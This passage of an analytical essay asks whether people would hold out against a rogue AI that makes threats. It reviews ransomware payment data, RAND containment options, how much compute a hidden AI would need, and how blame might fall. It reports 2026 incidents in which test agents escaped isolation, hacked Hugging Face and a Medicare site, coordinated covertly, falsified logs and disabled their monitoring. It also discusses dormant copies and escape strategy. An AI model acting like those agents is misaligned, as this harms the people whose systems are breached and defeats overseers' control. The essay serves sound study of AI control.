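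Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 seems to belong near the top of the table. The Americans had cut off Japan's oil. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions that autumn, the Americans added new conditions, then ten more demands in late November. Japan's leaders knew how much stronger America was, but they had concluded that the embargo would never end and that accepting it meant inevitable decline. Pauly admits that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical military government. Still, the case suggests that people who expect nothing from a settlement may fight even when they are very likely to lose.

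### What ransomware victims do

Ransomware is a real-world test of these ideas, because victims must decide whether to trust attackers who are usually beyond arrest. Several sources suggest that victims have become much less willing to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 79 percent of victims paid in 2022 and 28 percent in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Most of the fall came after 2024, when the rate was still about 63 percent.

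Gangs also claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. If all these figures are right, the number of victims who paid fell by about a third even though the total number of victims rose by half. But gangs may exaggerate their claims, which would make the payment rate look too low.

Payment has also become less common in Coveware's own cases. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports that only 23 percent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. The rate reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. Among victims whose data the attackers had stolen but not locked, it was 15 percent. Coveware says victims are increasingly aware of how badly things can go after they pay. For example, in June 2026 criminals stole data belonging to customers of Klue, a software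 company. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate group had kept samples and the victims' names.

A large survey shows no such collapse. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covered 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that had been attacked in the previous year. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 48 percent paid. That was the lowest share in three years, but only one point below the year before and far above the 26 percent in the company's 2020 survey. This figure includes only organisations that had lost access to their data, whereas the other two rates include victims with less at stake. Victims who can't work without their files still seem to pay about half the time.

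The gap between the 48 and 15 percent figures fits the argument about assurance. A victim can soon see whether a key unlocks its files, but can never confirm that a gang has deleted every copy. But the figures come from different groups of victims, and a company that can't operate may be more desperate than one that fears a leak.

Two attacks in 2017 come closer to isolating the effect of trust. The WannaCry virus locked 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded only $300 to $600 for each. Victims had little reason to think that paying would work, and the hackers made little effort to restore anyone's files. After a week, only 300 victims had paid, or just over 0.1 percent. NotPetya, which spread a month later, had no working key, and the two attacks together earned barely $100,000. Pauly takes this as evidence that few people pay without assurance that it will work. Some victims may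 have had nothing worth $300 on their computers, but this is unlikely to have been true of nearly all of them.

Backups lower *c*, the cost of refusing, whatever the victim thinks of the attacker. In the Sophos survey, 66 percent of organisations with encrypted data restored it from backups, up from 54 percent a year earlier, yet the share that paid hardly changed. At least 14 percent must have both paid and used backups. Better preparation does seem to help overall. Chainalysis credits the fall in payments to improved responses and closer attention from regulators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. But when a company refuses because it has good backups, we learn little about how much suffering it would accept.

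Costa Rica is the best-known case of a whole country refusing to pay a ransom. In April 2022 a gang called Conti locked computers at the finance ministry and other public bodies, demanding $10 million and later $20 million. Tax and customs systems stayed down for weeks, and customs officers went back to paper. Conti threatened to overthrow the government and urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets to demand that it pay. No protests for payment seem to have followed, although teachers protested when the disruption left some of them without wages. A new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency in May and also refused to pay.

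After Costa Rica refused to pay Conti, another gang, Hive, attacked its public health service at the end of May. Paying Conti might not have prevented that attack. Costa Ricans knew who had attacked them and could expect engineers to rebuild the systems eventually, so the case doesn't show how a country would respond to an attacker it thought it could never outlast.

In February 2024, hackers working with a gang called ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country struggled to get paid. Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, chose to pay the hackers $22 million. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept all the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack, and he said he still had the data. In April, a group called RansomHub demanded a second payment and published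 samples of patients' records. A government that made a deal with one faction of a divided AI might likewise face demands from another.

Nations differ from companies in ways that could make them more or less likely to give in. A company can pay quietly, claim on its insurance and ask the state for protection, while a government would have to concede to an AI in public, with no higher authority to turn to. A ransom usually gives a gang money but no further control over the victim, whereas data centres would give an AI more control, so nations have a stronger reason to refuse. But governments also have to keep services running for people who can't go elsewhere. In the Sophos survey, 72 percent of local and state governments with encrypted data paid, the highest rate of any sector, compared with 54 percent of central governments. Retailers, whose customers can usually shop elsewhere, had the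 lowest rate, at 32 percent.

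## Whether a distributed AI is really out of reach

Containing a distributed AI well enough to prevent serious harm would count as winning, even if parts of it survived. So *p*, the chance of winning by holding out, need not be near zero just because nobody could find every copy, though many people would put it there.

### Finding, punishing and denying

People who say an AI would be out of reach may mean that its victims couldn't find all of it, couldn't punish it, or couldn't cut off what it needs to operate.

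Finding every copy would be extremely hard. An AI is a set of files that anyone with access can duplicate, and an unused copy on a disk draws no power and sends no messages, though it also does no harm. To black out a city or bargain with a government, an AI has to run on a computer, where it occupies chips, uses electricity and exchanges data with other machines.

Punishing an AI means damaging something it values, and deleting a few of its copies may not do that. Taking away computing power might hurt an AI that is demanding data centres, and it would weaken the AI even if the AI didn't care about the loss. The most promising way to punish such an AI is therefore also a form of denial.

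Denial requires less than either, because it only has to keep the AI from carrying out its threats. The Allies ended the V-2 attacks on London by advancing until the launch crews had to withdraw, without destroying every launcher. A contained AI might survive for years on hidden disks, but the city would have its power back and the government would still have its data centres. So *p* is zero only if denial is impossible.

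### Measures with global reach

The most detailed pessimistic evidence comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered an AI that threatened a catastrophe and had spread around the world or soon would. He looked for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He says in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people often propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work.

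The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. The pulse would peak at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put some 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long. But the pulse from one explosion would reach three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The military would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

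Even then, many of the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. For this option to work, Vermeer writes, the pulse would have to damage enough electronics, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it, and other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked like a first strike. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold.

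The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But names are mainly a convenience for people, and capable software could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the system that routes traffic would require control of most of the world's largest network providers at once, and most of those are probably outside the United States.

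Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect, and companies have built or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would carry some of the rest. A shutdown would also leave the AI on the machines it already occupied, and people would have to remove it without the internet.

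The last option is to use other AI systems. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread across networks and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He considers such tools more promising than the other options, though still highly speculative. Defenders could run these tools on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines. However, the restrictions that keep a hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

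Vermeer concludes that none of these measures would be reliable. This is strong evidence that an American president would have no single way to reliably stop such an AI, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't contain one at all. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks into separate parts, which he thinks are probably critical to any overall strategy. Where authorities can identify specific targets, he suggests they might cut power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using nuclear weapons. He also expects that planning with other countries beforehand would create more options.

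His scenario is also harsher than the blackout because he supposes that the AI could survive and function without people to maintain it. An AI that threatens a city to get data centres probably isn't that independent, since it still needs something that people control.

### What a capable AI depends on

The more hopeful argument starts from what an AI needs, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides into five groups: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. An AI would need all five to operate globally, although it could keep going in one place with only some of them. Defenders can therefore attack whichever they control, without knowing exactly where the AI is.

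Gruetzemacher proposes that defenders escalate in steps. They would begin by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, or at most a single data centre. If that failed, they would shut down clusters of computers or whole cloud regions, cut networks and disable robots. They would shut off power and production across large areas only to prevent human disempowerment, since this would do terrible harm to the people who depend on them. Each measure would stay in force until defenders had confirmed the AI was no longer a threat.

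He borrows a distinction from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". While people can still regain control, they need a plan for doing so. Once they can't, no plan will work, so they have to prepare before the crisis begins to keep it from reaching that point. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain, perhaps with great sacrifice, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

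This distinction matters a great deal to whether people hold out. In the fuller inequality, "extremely costly" means a high *c*, the cost of resisting, while "impossible" means that *p* is zero. People might accept enormous costs for a fair chance of staying free, as many Ukrainians said they would. If officials called an AI unstoppable when they meant that stopping it would be ruinous, people might give up a fight whose costs they would have accepted.

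How hard an AI would be to contain depends on its ability and on how far it has spread into the systems around it. Gruetzemacher describes four cases:

| | Not yet widely established | Widely established |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of modest copies on cloud servers and home devices, hard to eradicate |
| **Highly capable** | A recent escapee that still depends on machines people can identify | An AI that has prepared for containment and may control money or physical assets |

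A highly capable AI is most vulnerable just after it escapes, so it would do better to spread before making threats, but it may not have time. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. Karnofsky makes the similar point that an AI making threats may be one that couldn't wait. If so, the AIs that blackmail people may tend to be the ones people can still contain.

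### How much an AI could hide

The need for chips and electricity limits how large an AI can become without anyone noticing. Karnofsky supposed, for illustration, that one copy of a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. If the copies used these chips with perfect efficiency, each chip could run about ten copies, at about 70 watts per copy.

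| Copies | Chips | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 300 million | 30 million | 21 gigawatts |

Cooling and wasted capacity would raise these rough figures, while better chips and more efficient software would lower them. But the rows differ so much that a severalfold error hardly matters. A thousand copies could fit in one room. A million would use about as much electricity as 60,000 American homes, and 300 million would need the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. The huge workforce in Karnofsky's argument could not run in secret on a few stolen machines.

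But a large power bill doesn't show who is using the electricity. Data centres already draw that much for ordinary customers, and a million copies of an AI spread over a hundred data centres might look like a hundred more of them. The electricity company sees the load, and the building's owner may see little more than a paid invoice. So physical limits expose a large AI only if somebody checks what the chips are doing. If governments knew where the most powerful chips were and could require their owners to account for them, they would have far fewer places to search. Otherwise, they might have to shut down many innocent users to stop one hidden AI.

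Home computers and phones are a poor substitute for data centres. Gruetzemacher expects that if an AI split itself across many such devices, the copies would run with severe delays. Ordinary devices can store an AI much better than they can run one, so an AI that retreated to them would be harder to find but also much less dangerous.

A small AI could still do great damage. An AI doing the work of a thousand capable hackers doesn't need a gigawatt of electricity, and damage to a power grid can last after the software that caused it has stopped running. Against an attacker of that size, protecting and repairing the grid might be more practical than looking for unusual power use.

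### Copies that outlast a shutdown

If containment works and the attacks stop, people will want their networks and data centres back, but some copies of the AI may still be on machines that the defenders never checked. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities restore everything without removing the AI, they will be roughly back where they were before. A hostile AI might have prepared for this by leaving inactive copies that would restart once conditions improved. Copies still running in confinement might also try to deceive or persuade the people working to remove them.

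He sees one sure way to avoid this: leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely. For example, a country might restore power but keep its networks disconnected until it had replaced the old computers. He doubts any government would go so far unless the attack had nearly destroyed humanity. If the AI stayed quiet, governments would be very tempted to reconnect.

Dormant copies make a complete victory over the AI unlikely, but they don't by themselves give it the power to coerce anyone. A copy that restarts would again need chips and electricity, and people who have been through one attack will probably have repaired the weaknesses it used and be watching for another. The returning AI could also have learned from its failure, so either side might win the second contest. Governments would have to prepare people for something like controlling a dangerous disease, where outbreaks have to be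 suppressed but the threat never finally ends. Otherwise, people who had expected every copy to be destroyed might take the first new outbreak as proof that they had lost.

Preparation could make such outbreaks less dangerous. Gruetzemacher's examples include power stations with physical shutdown controls that software can't override, and robots that stop working unless systems under human control regularly renew their permission to operate. He argues that defenders needn't outthink a superintelligent AI if their safeguards rest on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. The AI would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it. If an AI expected to fail, it might never attack, so the same measures could deter it without threatening anything it values.

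The hope in a RAND paper of protecting critical infrastructure from a superintelligence may be too optimistic. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post responding to the paper, argues that if defenders could do this, they would also have solved the problem of terrorists or rogue states using such an AI, and even freely available superintelligence would no longer threaten human survival. A claim with such large consequences needs more support than a list of promising safeguards. Real systems also have careless operators and forgotten connections, even when the mathematics behind them is sound.

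Gruetzemacher's framework also doesn't cover how people would detect a rogue AI or verify that they had found one. He says that no country could manage a widely spread AI without cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty, but he doesn't work out how governments would coordinate. An AI that is easy to contain in principle could still succeed if one government was slow to notice it or refused to switch off the machines running it.

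### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how quickly people can notice and trace AI agents that act without permission. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the evaluation organisation METR, examined the agents' messages and records and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It seems the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scoring them.

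According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had several earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a test of hacking ability but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software store. They took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way onto the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

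The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. After another internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was how OpenAI discovered it was the source of the attack. It announced this on 21 July. The Record noted that OpenAI did not say how long the agents had had access before anyone detected them.

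Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weakness that had let the attackers in, removed them from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It used an AI model on its own computers to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, after commercial models had refused to analyse the malicious code. Hugging Face did this without waiting to learn who the attackers were, which makes it a case of denial without attribution. But its defences may not be the only reason the attack ended, since many of the agents had stopped on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

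Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could stop the agents because they were running on its own computers. By 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the files needed to run them. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had overlooked. If a company can miss a version of its own model on its own machines, a government is unlikely to find every copy of an AI that is hiding from it.

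Removing a leading agent might only have made room for another. One agent took a leading role and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. It had already succeeded the agent that started the board. The message board was easier to attack. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate, and copies that can't communicate find it harder to work together.

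Defenders can't rely completely on the records that such agents leave. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to falsify the logs of their own actions, and had succeeded in falsifying parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the falsification they saw was minor and didn't keep them from reconstructing the attack. An AI with more time and skill might falsify its logs more effectively.

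The small number of agents involved is also worrying. By the rough estimate above, 700 copies would need only 70 chips, although each of these agents may have needed more or less computing power than Karnofsky's imaginary worker. An AI that small could hide among a hosting company's ordinary customers, and its electricity use would be hard to notice.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears it may be the last such warning. The agents were not trying to escape for good or to hold anyone to ransom. A more capable AI that was trying to do either might not go back to working on a company's test.

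### The Medicare breach

The other incident was less dramatic but took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the breach.

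Even then, the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had written to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves, and that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials in late September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long". His government closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems.

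These incidents show that people can be dangerously slow to notice what AI agents are doing. But in both cases the agents belonged to a company that could identify them and switch them off, so they were not out of reach. Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and then told the government. An AI that had left its developer's computers would have no owner to search the records or tell the government.

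An AI that wanted to bargain would eventually have to reveal itself, so slow detection would help it most before it made any demand. If it went unnoticed for twelve weeks, it might have time to get past the stage at which Gruetzemacher thinks it is most vulnerable, and to copy itself to places where no single company could shut down every copy. Investigators would then have to trace it through the records of many hosting companies in different countries. Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case within a day of comparing what they had found, but until then neither knew that the other had the missing evidence.

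## Whom people blame when the attacker is an AI

People attacked by an AI may turn their anger on its makers, a rival state or their own government. Whether this anger would help them hold out depends on whom they blame and what that party could do to end the attack.

Officials have rehearsed such an attack, psychologists have studied the wish to punish machines, and the AI break-ins of 2026 led to lawsuits.

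### Officials rehearse an attack by rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each run, between 11 and 14 people spent two hours playing members of the US National Security Council and advising the president on how to respond. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them very senior. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

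In the first of the exercise's two turns, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody told the participants who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories, and nobody knew their goals.

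In every run, participants discussed who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. The responses they favoured depended heavily on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
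| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI spreading | Partner whose help is urgent |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess in the first week could do lasting damage even if officials corrected it a week later. If American forces had already moved towards Taiwan, Chinese leaders might think a request to shut down their networks was a trick.

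The second turn is more encouraging, because every group of officials and analysts wanted to work with China once they knew that the attacker was a rogue AI. They wished the two governments had set up a private channel for such a crisis beforehand. They still worried that China or another state might exploit the chaos, and wanted ways to deter that.

However, participants in the exercise were told that an AI was responsible. Real officials would get an uncertain assessment, perhaps with some agencies dissenting, and surveys on cyberattacks suggest that people rely on their existing suspicions of rivals when the evidence is weak. A government could still start on some useful measures before it agreed on whom to blame. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous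 robots and vehicles.

Every group also wanted to counterattack against the AI, even though it had no obvious target and none of them knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, has since judged very unlikely to work. The groups also wanted to understand the AI's motives in order to communicate with it, so they may not have ruled out a bargain.

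Two groups discussed how the public might react. In the first turn they focused mainly on preventing panic. In the second they considered how civilians might protect themselves, but neither group settled what the government should encourage. Some participants thought the threat might justify a kind of civil defence in which people could even destroy machines that posed a risk. Others replied that vigilantes might make the damage worse by wrecking equipment the country needed to recover.

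This exercise is the closest thing to direct evidence about an attack by a distributed AI, but it provides little evidence about resolve. The participants were experts guessing at how the public would behave, and none of them had gone without power or water. The AI made no demands, so they never had to decide whether to concede. RAND's analysts worked from notes of the discussions and did not report how many participants preferred each response. The exercise does show how much a government's plans could depend on whom it blames.

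### Wanting to punish a machine

In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, predicted that robots would leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserved it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When something causes serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it.
2. Robots that act on their own will cause more and more harm.
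3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the people who made them.
4. Often neither will deserve it, because the robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires and their makers could not foresee what they would do.
5. The wish for retribution will then have no proper target.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves. People also tend to base punishments more on what the offender deserves than on what would prevent future harm. For the fourth step, he adds that large teams build complex robots, so each member gets only a small share of any blame that reaches the makers.

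He doubts that punishing a company would satisfy anyone. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers and chief executives to suffer, and fining the banks did not satisfy them. He worries that people who find no proper target will settle for a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take the law into their own hands.

One reply is to hold a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, much as military commanders can be responsible for their troops. Danaher accepts that this might work, especially if the law set out the rule in advance, but it could also be unjust. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. The rule would also be hard to apply to an AI built by a loose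 network of people with no clear leader.

Danaher was writing about ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting someone. An AI that cuts off a city's water to get what it wants is different, because it harms people on purpose. Philosophers may still doubt that it is morally responsible, but its victims probably won't. They would think it deserved punishment but have no way to punish it. This could be just as frustrating as having no culprit, and could push them to blame the same substitutes.

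There is some evidence that people want to punish AI systems, though Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, found very little research that measures this wish directly. They describe studies by Lima and colleagues in which participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But the participants doubted that punishment would work as retribution or stop an AI from repeating its mistakes. Most were also unwilling to let an AI have property or independence, though the researchers thought an AI would need these before anyone could take something away from it.

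Punishing the developer instead of the AI may be more practical, but Ungless and colleagues cite the argument that victims can't choose to be satisfied by the suffering of a substitute. They use the term "satisfaction gap" for the possible difference between what the law does and what the public wants. They also ask who "the accused" would be if an AI were distributed or existed in several versions. Deleting a copy may not feel like a punishment, since earlier research found that people don't see being switched off as inherently harmful to an AI.

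An older experiment in the review bears more directly on coercion. Ferdig and Mishra had people play a game in which a computer program divided a sum of money unfairly. Participants were willing to give up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. In the inequality *p* × *V* + *R* > *H*, this looks like a small *R*, the value of refusal for its own sake. People may therefore feel some spite towards a machine that treats them badly, and insulting demands from an AI might provoke more. But losing a few dollars in a game is far less serious than going a month without running water, and the participants' second thoughts suggest that the spite may not last.

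People also attack the machines they can reach. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) describes how people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked hard in front of them, apparently in retaliation. The car that killed Herzberg belonged to Uber and the vans belonged to Waymo, so if people were taking revenge, they took it on machines that had nothing to do with her death.

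Kraaijeveld mainly argues that such feelings don't justify punishing anyone. He draws on the idea that anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as discouraging them from doing harm again. If so, feeling that a culprit should suffer *whatever the effects* is not evidence that they should. He concludes that people should learn to control their wish for retribution when nobody is to blame, as they might control an unwanted prejudice. This is a reasonable ideal, but a government could hardly count on people living up to it during a long blackout.

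When people have to choose between blaming humans and blaming AI, they tend to blame humans, at least for everyday harms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 American adults between January and May 2026. They described cases such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). The average rank was about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer, and 2.2 for the AI. These averages are close, so opinion was divided. If an AI attacked on its own, there would be no user to blame, so people might blame the developer most.

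Frightening news may not change this ranking much. Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they blamed users and developers about as much as before. The result for blaming the AI itself was inconclusive. The survey ended before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and an actual attack could affect people more than an article.

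### Lawsuits after the 2026 incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, four months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (OpenAI's foundation and its business).

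The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each case counted as one violation by each defendant, 80 cases would cost only $400,000, which is trivial for such a company. If the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, the total could be enormous. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to public safety than the fine.

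California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects the idea that the AI was the real culprit. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

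If Bonta is right, there is no retribution gap here. Danaher's fourth step assumes that makers can't foresee what their machines will do, and he accepts that reckless makers can deserve blame. Each incident also makes the next easier to foresee, so surprise should become a weaker excuse over time.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an Associated Press story.

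Companies have a motive to blame their machines. Ungless and colleagues discuss Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from false information that its chatbot had given a customer. The airline lost the case because it was as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website. Bonta's approach may therefore be fairer. But it doesn't treat an AI as an enemy in its own right, and the argument that an attack would unite humanity depends on people seeing the AI that way. If people blamed a company for a blackout, they might feel no more solidarity with the rest of the world than they do after an oil spill.

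On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which sets out their case, begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents. It also covers an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, as well as two incidents in which Anthropic's models made a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. After the attack by one company's agents, these groups want to restrain the whole industry, much as people in experiments judge all AIs by the actions of one.

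Before the attack on Hugging Face, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms from ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Naming Altman fits Danaher's view that people want a person to answer for harm, though lawyers can have other reasons for suing an executive.

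The federal government has been slower to act against the companies. Swenson describes President Trump as a supporter of rapid AI development who has largely let the companies police themselves but has said he is open to more safeguards. Congress had not regulated AI either, but Democrats, who won control of it in the November elections, have stressed the need for rules.

These lawsuits are only a rough guide to public anger. Bonta is an elected politician and the four groups campaign on technology and consumer safety, so they may be angrier or better organised than most people. It was also unusually easy to blame a company in this case. By the time anyone sued, the attack was over and everyone knew who had built the agents. OpenAI was also easy to find and had plenty of money. During an attack by an AI of unknown origin, people might have no company to sue.

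### Whether anger at the makers helps

Anger at an AI company differs from anger at immigrants or an innocent foreign country because the company may be able to help stop the attack. It may have the attacker's files and training records, and it may be able to switch off any copies on its own machines, as OpenAI did in July. Public pressure could force a reluctant company to switch them off even if that would cost it a lot of money.

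Anger could do even more good before an attack, if companies fear it. Danaher expects managers who knew they would answer for their robots to be more careful about releasing them and to build in protections such as kill switches. In the language of coercion, this is denial, because an AI that is kept from escaping can't make demands.

Once an attack has begun, however, the government needs the company's help. Participants in RAND's exercise noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to say as little as possible. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and heavily edited copies of a few dozen messages. Other governments could use the missing details to protect themselves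 from similar attacks.

It is unclear how much the threat of legal action caused this secrecy. Bonta says OpenAI was already hiding incidents, having publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80. But he also supports his case with OpenAI's own reports, including its admission that some of its agents had disabled their monitoring, so other companies could conclude that admitting problems is dangerous. If a company discovered that one of its models had escaped, its lawyers might want a week to think, just when the AI would be easiest to contain. A law that reduced some penalties for companies that reported an escape immediately, and punished concealment severely, could maintain legal pressure without encouraging this delay.

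Companies might also hesitate to help one another trace an escaped AI. Tanaka's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI development. The subscribers argue that the agreement was illegal and harmed paying customers. Tracing an escaped AI could require rival companies to exchange technical secrets within hours. Although this is different from agreeing to slow down development, the companies would share the information more quickly if they already knew it was legal.

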